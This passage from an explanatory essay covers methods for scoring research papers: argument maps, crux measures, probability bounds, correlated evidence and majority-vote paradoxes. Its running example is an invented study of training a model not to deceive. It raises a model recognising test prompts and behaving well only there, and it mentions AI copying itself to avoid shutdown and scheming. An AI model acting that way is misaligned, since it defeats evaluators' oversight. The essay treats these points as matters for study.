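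A second rater, Ben, finds the paper more convincing than the rater in the previous section did. He thinks the test results alone would make C 40% likely and the probe results alone 50%. His uncertainty about a premise is 1 minus the probability he gives it. He gives each measurement an uncertainty of 0.02, U1 0.6 and U2 0.5, so most of his doubt about each line falls on its bridge premise.

| Claim | Essentialness | Uncertainty | Product |
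|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P4 (each) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| U1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| U2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B1 to B6 (each) | 0 | any | 0 |

Ben should check U1 first, because its product is thirty times that of any measurement. The two bridge premises account for 0.55 of the total of 0.59, but neither appears in the claim list used to give the paper its score of 0.92. Someone who checked that list entry by entry would spend half the effort on background claims with a product of 0.

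The strong version of U1 only restates the step, so it gives Ben nothing to investigate. He can use the product to choose which gap to work on, and the map's narrower U1 for an idea of how to work on it. He could look for evidence on whether models that pass tests like this one also behave well on very different prompts.

Small uncertainties can add up, as they do in the lottery, where every premise has a degree of 1 and an uncertainty of only 0.001. If a paper needed forty separate measurements, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, the measurements alone would add up to an uncertainty of 0.8. A rater should therefore compare groups of similar claims as well as single ones.

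The product can also be high for a claim that isn't worth investigating. A rater who is certain that a premise is false gives it an uncertainty of 1, the highest possible. That premise may ruin the argument, but the rater has nothing left to learn about whether it is true. Deciding what to investigate requires a measure of how much the findings would change the rater's mind.

### Cruxes as expected changes of view

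*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) quantifies the idea of a crux with two measures. The study was about forecasts, but the measures work for any question *Q* and conclusion *C*.

The value of information is how much a person expects to learn about *C* from the answer to *Q*. It depends on how far each possible answer would move the person and on how likely each answer is:

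$$V=P(Q)\,D\big(P(C\mid Q),\,P(C)\big)+P(\text{not }Q)\,D\big(P(C\mid\text{not }Q),\,P(C)\big)$$

$$D(a,b)=a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Here *D* measures the distance from the old probability, *b*, to the new one, *a*, and is 0 if the answer leaves the probability unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. To make the result easier to read, they divide it by the value of learning for certain whether *C* is true.

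A question's value of discrimination is how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. A positive value marks a convergent crux, and a negative value marks a divergent one, where they should expect the disagreement to grow.

The table compares Ana, the rater from the previous section, with Ben to show how the two measures differ. It uses the map's original U1 and U2, and treats each line as if it were the paper's only evidence. The expected change is how many percentage points the rater's view of C would move on average.

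| Premise | Rater | Chance that it is true | C if true | C if false | C now | Expected change | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Ana | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 6% |
| U1 | Ben | 50% | 70% | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 30% |
| U2 | Ana | 40% | 55% | 10% | 28% | 22 points | 21% |
| U2 | Ben | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 16 points | 13% |

Ben would learn most from checking U1, the premise that the product also ranked first for him. Ana would learn more about C from testing the probe. She doubts that the test results could show much, since she would put C at 30% even if the disposition had changed.

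To settle their disagreement, they should test the probe. They now differ by 22 points on line B. After the test, they would differ by 5 points if the probe still works and agree if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues combine two people's probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which here gives a 62% chance that the probe works. The expected gap after the test is therefore about 3 points.

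Learning whether U1 is true would move both raters but would not, on average, bring them closer together. Ana and Ben are 20 points apart on line A. If U1 is false, they would agree, but if it is true, the gap would grow to 40 points, so the expected gap is still 20. On the logarithmic scale, the expected gap would grow. Ana and Ben already agree about how likely U1 is, but they disagree about what it would prove.

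Both measures give little weight to unlikely events. If someone showed that the team had invented P2, line A would fail, but a rater who puts the chance of this at 2% expects to learn little by checking. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately. A rater could do the same, since checking for invented data may take so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

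### The study of disagreement about AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who researched and knew the subject well. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued online and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

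The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

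The table gives median results for five questions. The middle columns show, for each group, the value of information as a share of the maximum. The last column shows the share of disagreement that the answer should remove between two people, one from each group. A negative figure means their disagreement should grow.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned | Disagreement removed |
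|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
| Will two major powers be at war for at least a year? | 0.00% | 2.04% | 2.11% |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| Will US economic growth average 4% or more? | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 0.00% | 2.43% | −10.33% |

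Even the best of these questions explained little of the disagreement. Learning whether evaluators found the abilities would reduce the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.48. The sceptic in that pair would stay near 0.2% either way, while the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% if evaluators found the abilities and down to 19.4% if they didn't. Both thought a finding unlikely, so the expected gap shrinks mainly because the concerned participant would probably become less worried.

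The question about alignment researchers shows that a strong crux for one side can widen a dispute. It had the highest value for the concerned group of any question due by 2030. One concerned participant put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. The sceptic paired with this participant put the risk at almost zero and would not change that estimate either way. The sceptic also gave a halving only a 1% chance, so the most likely result was a wider gap.

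For each group, the most informative question by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If someone rating a paper gave that kind of answer, we would learn whom they trust but not which part of the argument they doubt. It is better to ask raters to choose their cruxes from the claims on the map.

A well-chosen question can still have a low value. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%. The questions also concerned the next few years, while the forecasts ran to 2100. Each person's own best question had a higher share than the group medians suggest, with a median of 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. Ana and Ben's larger shares are invented, and real raters may have weaker cruxes. With 11 people in each group, a different sample could change the ranking of most questions.

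People may not change their beliefs as they predict they will. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, not to the discussions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done joint research with opponents, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. A panel could therefore record what raters expect to conclude from a new result and compare it with what they conclude when the result arrives.

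Conditional questions also need careful wording. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that their question could mean "how would this event affect the risk?" or "what would you believe on learning that it had happened?" Most participants seemed to answer the second version. The two versions can also have different answers when the question is about a paper. For example, a rater who learned that the probe still works after training with M might suspect that M had changed the model very little, which would be a reason to doubt C. Raters should use the second version and take into account everything they would infer from the result.

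The numbers also omit the rater's reasons. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* says the study did better than similar projects, but its author still could not use the listed cruxes to update a model of the world. A rater who writes "U2, 22 points" should add a sentence explaining why a working probe would matter so much.

### Grading criticisms by what they threaten

Reviewers often write criticisms instead of rating claims, and a criticism can be correct without mattering. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, graded criticisms on both counts. They call a criticism sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it gives at least moderate reason to doubt one of the paper's main claims or the central evidence for one. They developed these criteria by asking seven AI researchers to grade criticisms and explain their grades.

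The dataset has 23,215 points about 989 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2020 and 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62.4% of the points and a language model wrote the rest. GPT-5.2 extracted three to six main claims from each paper, with their evidence. GPT-5.4 then matched each point to the claim it most directly challenged and graded the point on soundness, claim linkage and severity. Claim linkage runs from 0 for an unrelated point to 3 for a direct challenge, and severity runs from 0 for negligible damage to 3 for significant damage. A substantive point must score at least 2 on both linkage and severity.

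The severity scale measures how much damage a point would do if it were correct, while soundness is about whether it is correct. This separates importance from doubt, as do the two factors multiplied together for claims, essentialness and uncertainty.

| Kind of review point | Share |
|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 27.1% |
| Sound but not substantive | 27.9% |
| Not sound | 45.0% |

Of the sound criticisms, 94.6% had a clear link to a main claim, but only 49.2% were severe enough to do it much damage. Asking whether an objection concerns the conclusion therefore filters out very little, so a rater also has to ask how much of the argument would still hold if the objection were correct.

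Three doctoral students who independently graded 226 points about seven papers agreed only moderately. The average correlation between two students' rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.64 for soundness, 0.61 for the link to a claim and 0.56 for severity. GPT-5.4 agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another, which supports using it in place of one student. However, a single severity grade from either the model or a student is weak evidence.

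Ryu and colleagues used the grades to train PaperCritic, a small model that writes reviews. They first trained it on sound and substantive points. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both the share of its own points that met that standard and the share of known good points that it covered. The table gives average results on 100 test papers, with F1 combining the two shares.

| Model | Own points that were good | Known good points covered | F1 |
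|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |

Claude Opus 5 found far more of the known problems but mixed them with many weaker criticisms. PaperCritic was more selective, though over half of its criticisms still failed the standard. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. In a small human comparison, experts preferred PaperCritic's review to DeepSeek's for five of seven papers.

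The grades for substantiveness contributed less to this result than those for soundness. F1 fell to 36.1 without the substantiveness reward and to 17.6 without the soundness reward. Training also helped PaperCritic in other fields. On papers from Nature journals, its F1 score was 58.7, compared with 22.7 for the untrained model. But its style narrowed. After reinforcement learning, 71.9% of its points included the words "can you", while none had before.

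These grades do not record which line of support a criticism attacks. In the invented paper, one reviewer might object that the test prompts are too narrow and another that training may have altered what the probe reads. Each objection might get a 2 for severity, because C keeps some support from the other line, but together they weaken both lines. Two objections to the test prompts might get the same grades even though they would not affect the probe evidence. A rater can see the difference by attaching each objection to the map.

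## How to turn the ratings into a score

Anyone who ranks papers or trains a model on expert ratings needs one number per paper. Several rules can turn the same ratings into that number, and their results for the invented paper range from 0.38 to 0.92.

### Comparing the rules

All the figures below except the list score use Ben's uncertainties of 0.02 for each measurement, 0.6 for U1 and 0.5 for U2. The bridge premises are again the strong versions, which make each line valid. Each must state a dependable connection, for example that deception falls this far on the test prompts only when the disposition is gone. Such a claim can be false even if C is true. If U1 meant only that P1 and P2 are not both true while C is false, and U2 were read the same way, both would be true whenever C is true. Since Ben is nearly certain of the measurements, both would also be about as probable as C, so he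 couldn't consistently give one 40% and the other 50%.

| Rule | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List score | 11 ÷ 12 | 0.92 |
| Weakest claim, line A | lowest of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weakest claim, line B | lowest of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product, line A | 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Product, line B | 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Both lines, treated as independent | 1 − (0.62 × 0.52) | 0.68 |
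| Adams's weighted bound | 1 − 0.59 | at least 0.41 |
| Bound from the better line | 1 − 0.54 | at least 0.46 |

The list score assumes that every claim matters equally and that the links between claims don't matter. The weakest-claim rule assumes that doubts overlap completely, so that a measurement is wrong only when the bridge premise is also false. Multiplying along a line assumes that the premises are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another.

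Within a line, the choice between the weakest-claim rule and the product hardly matters here. Nearly all of Ben's doubt about line A is about U1, so the chance that all three premises are true must be between 0.36 and 0.40, however the doubts are related. The choice matters much more when doubt is spread over many claims. If a paper depends on forty measurements, each with a 0.98 chance of being correct, the weakest-claim rule gives 0.98 and the product gives 0.45.

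The sixth rule combines the lines by multiplying their chances of failing, 0.62 and 0.52, and subtracting the result from 1. This gives 0.68, the chance that at least one line has only true premises. The score measures how well the paper supports C, not how likely C is to be true, since C could be true even if both lines fail.

To calculate the probability of C, Ben would also need the 10% he gave it before seeing any evidence. The test results alone raise that to 40%, which multiplies the odds by 6, and the probe results alone raise it to 50%, which multiplies them by 9. If the two results are independent evidence, together they multiply the odds by 54 and make C 86% likely. Ben's 40% and 50% already include the starting 10%, so they are slightly high as ratings of the bridge premises.

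### Adams's bounds

Adams's theorems put a limit on doubt without assuming independence. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

$$U(C)\le\sum_i U(p_i)$$

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false, so the conclusion's chance of being false can't exceed that sum either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1966.

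The sum counts premises that the conclusion doesn't need. In the earlier example about a meeting, if the premises about the chair, the treasurer, the secretary and the guest have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, the sum is 9/11, and nearly half of it comes from the irrelevant guest. Dropping the guest gives 5/11. Adams and Levine's refinement weights each uncertainty by the premise's degree of essentialness, *E*:

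$$U(C)\le\sum_i E(p_i)\,U(p_i)$$

With the treasurer and the secretary each counting half, the bound falls to 3/11.

For the invented paper, the uncertainties of P1 to P4, U1 and U2 add up to 1.18, which rules nothing out because no uncertainty can exceed 1. Each of these premises has a degree of 1/2, so the weighted bound is 0.59. The map shows two lines of support for C, and both must fail for C to be false. The uncertainties add up to 0.64 on line A and 0.54 on line B, so the uncertainty of C can't exceed 0.54. This bound is better than the weighted one, which is the average of the two sums and so can never be below the smaller sum. When a paper has separate lines of support, it's worth adding up each line as well.

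These bounds describe the worst case. According to the encyclopedia, if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This happens when no two premises are false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. So Ben's figures guarantee support of at least 0.46, but the best estimate may be higher.

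Theodore Hailperin and Nils Nilsson later extended the method to premises whose probabilities are known only within a range. If Ben could say only that U2 was between 40% and 60% likely, the guarantee would drop to 0.36. None of these guarantees holds with the map's original U1 and U2, which are too narrow to make the lines valid.

### Why independence is the dangerous assumption

Ben's ratings give a 0.68 chance that at least one line is sound, assuming the two lines are independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0.46, if line A holds only when line B does, to 0.90, if the two never hold together.

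*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a similar example from safety engineering. Two reasons that each give 49% confidence in a claim together give 74% if they are independent, but anywhere from 49% to 98% if they might not be. The paper also applies different rules to one set of ratings, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relation between the three supporting claims | Rule | Confidence in the conclusion |
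|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may be related in any way | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All remove the same doubts | Highest rating | 0.90 |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

Most of this spread comes from whether the premises support the conclusion jointly or separately, which a rater can see on the map. The difference between 0.90 and 0.997 depends on whether the premises are independent, and the arrows don't show that.

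In the invented paper, one doubt could affect both lines. Suppose the probe read the model's answers to the same 500 test prompts, and the model has learned to recognise prompts of this kind and behaves differently on them. Low deception on those prompts would then say little about its disposition, and neither would a quiet probe. Both strong bridge premises therefore need a shared assumption, that the model behaves on the test prompts as it does elsewhere. If *s* is the chance that this assumption holds, *a* and *b* are the chances that each line is sound, and the remaining doubts are independent, then the chance that at least one line is sound is

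$$a+b-\frac{ab}{s}$$

With *a* = 0.38 and *b* = 0.48, the results are:

| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Chance that at least one line is sound |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 |

Ben's ratings of U1 and U2 don't change from row to row, only how much of his doubt about them has a common source. In the last row, the second line of support adds almost nothing to the 0.48 that the probe results provide alone. Nobody could detect this from his separate ratings, so raters should say how much of their doubt about each line comes from an assumption the lines share.

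The same mistake can occur across a whole body of research. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The papers might all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail together. Suppose each paper leaves a 40% doubt. Multiplying the ten doubts, as if the papers were independent, gives about 1 in 10,000. But if half of each paper's doubt is about the shared theory, the combined doubt is at least 20%.

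Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can make a safety assessment badly overconfident even when every paper in it is correct up to its stated uncertainty. They expect the problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, because the systems share training data and other features and can produce far more papers than anyone can compare. Human reviewers also share biases. Some links are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others exist only across a group of papers, with no correlation between any two of them. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but it would require trusting the judgement used to pick them.

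Breaking the assessment into smaller questions doesn't solve this. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods for supervising AI through smaller questions have no satisfactory way to recombine answers that are correlated probabilities. They suggest Bayesian belief networks as a possible starting point. These diagrams record how the probability of each claim depends on other claims.

Bloomfield and Rushby use such a network to model software testing. The specification affects both the software and the standard that the tests compare it with, so an error in the specification can make both wrong. With their invented probabilities, faulty software passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring a check that the specification is testable reduces this to 13%. They consider the relationships the network shows more important than the numbers. A program can't derive such a network from an argument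 map, because the map doesn't contain the dependencies.

### How errors travel through a map

If the team miscounted and P2 is false, the claim that M reduces deception loses its support, although nothing is wrong with the step that leads to it. The step from that claim to C is weak even if every count is right. Recounting could fix the first fault, but the second needs new evidence or a weaker conclusion. A rater should record each fault only where it occurs and let the calculation carry its effect forward.

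*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for solutions to mathematical problems. A native error is a fault in the step itself, such as a miscalculation, while an accumulation error is a valid step with at least one incorrect premise. An example in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an accumulation error arises. A model states that the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992, when the correct year is 1990. Its next step, subtracting 1992 from 2025 to find how long ago that was, is valid but uses the wrong date.

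In Mukherjee and colleagues' method, a language model first identifies each step's premises, which are the earlier steps it relies on. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises only. A program follows the links between steps and marks a step as an accumulation error if it is sound but has an incorrect premise. For comparison, the same models classified each step after reading the whole solution up to that point. The table gives the percentage of steps the models classified correctly in wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

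| Model | What it read | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole solution so far | 97 | 61 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 89 | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | Whole solution so far | 96 | 48 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94 | 55 | 45 |

Models that read the whole solution missed most accumulation errors, probably in part because each such step looks fine. The premises helped a great deal but led to more false alarms on correct steps. The models found their own premises for this test, and the best identified over 90% of the right ones on several sets of problems. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference answers. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its annotations and found problems with 5 of the error labels. The models are old by now, but the distinction doesn't depend on their ability.

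The rule for accumulation errors needs to change before it can work on an argument map. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as the minimal set it needs, so one incorrect premise is enough to undermine the step. In the invented paper, a false P4 breaks line B but not line A. An error should therefore affect only its own line, and C should lose all its support only when every line is broken.

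### Keeping a claim only if its premises survive

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, use the dependencies between claims to decide which parts of an answer to keep. They were improving on a method that removes doubtful claims one at a time. In one example, about points on a straight line, that method removed the false claims but also a true equation that a later step used. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader couldn't see where the later step came from.

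Their standard is coherent factuality. An ordered list of claims *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>n</sub>* meets it if, for every *i*,

$$y_i\text{ is deducible from }(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\,X,\,C_{\text{true}}$$

where *X* is the question and *C*<sub>true</sub> is a body of accepted knowledge, such as a textbook. They leave "deducible" undefined because it depends on the reader. A professional mathematician may see at once that a claim follows when a schoolchild would need more steps.

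The method has a language model split an answer into claims and draw a graph of which claims rely on which. It gives each claim a risk score, based mainly on how often the claim reappears when a model answers the question five more times. It then removes claims whose scores are above a threshold, along with any claim that relies on one of them. To set the threshold, Rubin-Toles and colleagues used answers that people had already checked. If the new question comes from the same source as the questions behind the *n* checked answers, and *α* is the error rate the user will accept, the filtered answer is coherently factual with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. If the graphs are good and every original answer contains an error, the probability is also at most 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1).

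On competition mathematics problems, the filter made 90% of answers coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of their claims. Filtering without the graph missed its targets. The graph also made the remaining text more useful. Before filtering, 28% of the model's answers contained errors. When the researchers filtered the answers at the strictest setting and asked the model to fill in the gaps, the error rate fell to 10%. With the filter that ignored dependencies, it fell only to 26%.

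Research papers don't fit the method as well. Rubin-Toles and colleagues assume that a deducible claim stays deducible when someone adds more good information, which is true of proofs but not of abductive arguments. Their graphs also can't represent separate support, where a claim follows from either of two others. The model that drew the graphs had trouble with long answers. For the biographies from *FActScore*, it produced nonsensical graphs that contained cycles, since the facts in a biography mostly don't depend on one another.

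For the invented paper, a strict filter would remove C and keep the other eleven claims. The share of claims kept would be 11/12, the same as the list score, so the useful result is that the filter removed the main conclusion.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, extend coherent factuality to scientific text by requiring each claim to agree with established science as well as follow from earlier claims. Their system checks each claim as a model writes it, and if one fails, the model tries again from the last accepted point. The system answered 50.1% of a set of physics problems correctly, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4, and its measure of scientific validity rose from 76.8% to 91.7%.

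These results are weak evidence that tracking dependencies helps. When Mo and colleagues removed the dependency graph and kept the other checks, accuracy on the physics problems rose to 53.1% and validity to 92.1%. The paper also gives two different accuracy figures for GPT-4 on the same problems, and it repeats the 2025 paper's account of the failed biography graphs almost word for word. The physics problems have known answers, so even a result without these flaws would be little evidence of how well the method works on papers whose conclusions are in dispute.

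### The case against numbers

Safety engineers have disagreed for years about whether to put numbers on arguments. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system such as an aircraft's controls is safe enough to use. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve ways of calculating confidence in such arguments. The only support for most of the proposals was a worked example whose result looked plausible. When Graydon and Holloway altered these examples, nine of the techniques gave implausible results.

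One of Graydon and Holloway's arguments covers 21 hazards. The technique gives the claim that the system handles them all a rating of 0.801. When the rating for the evidence about one hazard falls from 0.80 to 0.05, the overall rating drops only to 0.765. Good evidence about the other hazards hides the failure, just as true background claims hide the invented paper's unsupported conclusion. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the rating fell to 0.079. The way an analyst happened to divide the hazards affected the rating far more than the failed evidence did.

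With another technique, lowering an analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Only one of the twelve techniques had been tested in an experiment. Its developers asked 31 students to rate steps in arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much as the students' repeated ratings differed from each other, roughly one point at most. That is encouraging, but the developers seem to have used the same ratings to build the technique and to test it.

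Other objections apply even to a well-designed rule. Nobody has reliable data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim, so the inputs are opinions. Few proposals include guidance on what decision a given result should lead to. A figure such as 0.765 also looks precise, which can lead people to trust it more than the same opinion in words. Graydon and Holloway argue that the people proposing a technique have to show that it gives trustworthy results, but they don't dispute probability theory itself.

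Verbal ratings can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. They give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an opposite case. Engineers had serious concerns about how a seal would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

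In Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), assessors put a number on their confidence last. They first judge whether the argument is logically sound, then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it, and record how its authors dealt with each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the reason for this order: probabilistic methods are poorly suited to checking whether an argument's logic holds, so methods that skip the first step produce questionable results.

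Even then, the calculation has a limited role. SRI's *Confidence Measures*, slides from the research institute where Rushby works, recommends using numbers to keep track of an argument's weak and strong parts, not to make the overall decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend two of their earlier rules, the product and the sum of doubts, for general use. Both give very low confidence in the final claim of a large argument, whatever its structure. For example, the product for a hundred premises at 99% each is 37%. The rules still suit some cases. In a plan for withdrawing a dangerous AI system, people must detect an attack, revise the safety case and then take the system offline. If the chances of success are 48%, 81% and 56%, each assuming that the earlier stages succeeded, the product of 22% is exactly the chance that all three succeed, while the sum of doubts gives 0.

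Few research papers would get past the first two stages of *Assurance 2.0*. The invented paper has no answer to the doubts about U1 and U2, so an assessor would send it back without a number. That is reasonable when assessing an aircraft, but it doesn't help someone compare fifty unfinished arguments. Listing the unanswered objections before calculating is still useful, because the rater is then less likely to be misled by a calculation that leaves them out.

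### Capping the score

A simpler rule avoids most of these problems. A paper's score can't be higher than the rating of its main conclusion's support:

$$\text{score}=\min(\text{support for the main conclusion},\ \text{other marks})$$

The other marks might be the list score or the result of an audit of the paper's data and references. They can lower the final score, but they can't raise it above the cap. The cap prevents good ratings elsewhere from offsetting a failure at the conclusion, as they could if the ratings were averaged.

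After rating each line, the rater sets the cap directly by judging how well all the lines together support C, and uses the calculations as a check. Ben's ratings allow a cap anywhere from 46% to 90%, and he chooses 50% because he thinks the model may recognise the test prompts. A rater who wants to set the cap above the better line's rating should write down why the doubts about each line are separate.

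Under this rule, the invented paper scores 0.50. A paper with the same list score but a conclusion rated 0.95 scores 0.92.

The remaining ratings form a profile, which goes to readers and authors alongside the score.

| Part of the profile | Ben's entry for the invented paper |
|---|---|
| Support for C from both lines | 50% |
| Test results alone | 40%, limited by U1 |
| Probe results alone | 50%, limited by U2 |
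| Doubt common to both lines | The model may recognise the test prompts. |
| Strongest conclusion rated at least 80% | M reduces deception on new prompts written in the same way. |
| Claims supported | 11 of 12 |

The cap answers some of Graydon and Holloway's objections better than others. Adding background claims or dividing the evidence more finely gives a rater no reason to change the judgement about C. Using only the anchored ratings, such as 50% and 80%, avoids the false precision of a figure like 0.68. Users still have to decide in advance what the scores mean in practice, for instance that nobody should build on a conclusion rated below 80% without new evidence. The cap also remains an opinion, and it makes the score depend heavily on one judgement. None of the studies described here has tested it.

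It also rewards modest conclusions. If the invented paper claimed only that M reduces deception on the test prompts, the cap would rise from 50% to about 95% with the same experiment. The higher cap is fair as a measure of support, since the evidence does establish the smaller claim, but it is a poor measure of how much the paper contributes. The profile therefore needs a separate entry for how important the conclusion would be if true.

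## How to combine raters who disagree

Ben by himself set the cap on the invented paper's score, but a panel of experts produces several sets of ratings, and someone has to combine them. The obvious method, a majority vote on each claim, can lead to a set of verdicts that nobody on the panel holds.

### Majorities for the premises and against the conclusion

Suppose three raters judge the invented paper, each from a different school (a group of researchers who share assumptions about what counts as progress or evidence). They consider only the test results and answer yes or no to each claim. P is the claim that the drop in deception is real, Q that such a drop shows a changed disposition, and C that M removes the disposition to deceive. The raters agree to treat C as established only if both P and Q hold.

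Dana's school trusts broad behavioural tests, and she accepts both premises. Emil accepts that deception dropped, but his school expects models to recognise tests and behave well on them, so he rejects Q. Farah would take a real drop as good evidence of a changed disposition, but her school is strict about measurement. She suspects that whoever judged the answers was more lenient after training, so she rejects P.

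| Rater | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each rater is consistent. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them by the panel's own rule. The verdicts would also mislead the paper's author by suggesting that the premises are true and the step from them to the conclusion is bad, when all three raters accept that step.

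The problem comes from law. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces the standard example to a 1993 article by Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. Mongin also distinguishes the doctrinal paradox from the discursive dilemma, which many writers treat as the same thing. The doctrinal paradox is that a court can reach one decision by voting on the issues and the opposite decision by voting on the case. The discursive dilemma, a more general version due to the philosopher Philip Pettit, is that majority verdicts on connected claims can contradict one another.

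A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, an online summary of the problem, objects that there is no single majority, because different people form the majority on each question. This is correct and explains how the verdicts can conflict even when nobody has reasoned badly. But a training process that used the bottom row as a reward would treat it as one judge's opinion.

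### How often the conflict arises

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how likely such conflicts are. In his model, each rater independently has a fixed chance of holding each combination of views. Suppose 33% of raters accept both premises, 33% accept only P, 33% accept only Q and 1% accept neither. A panel of three is then in conflict only if, like Dana, Emil and Farah's, it has one rater of each common type. The three types can be assigned to three people in six ways, so the chance is 6 × 0.33³, or about 22%.

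| Accept both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 raters | 11 raters | 31 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 62% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 36% | 52% | 58% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 30% | 28% | 16% |
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |

Adding raters makes the conflict more likely in the top row because about two thirds of raters accept each premise but only a third accept both, and a larger panel reflects those shares more closely. Adding raters eventually makes the conflict less likely in the third row, where more than half of raters accept both premises.

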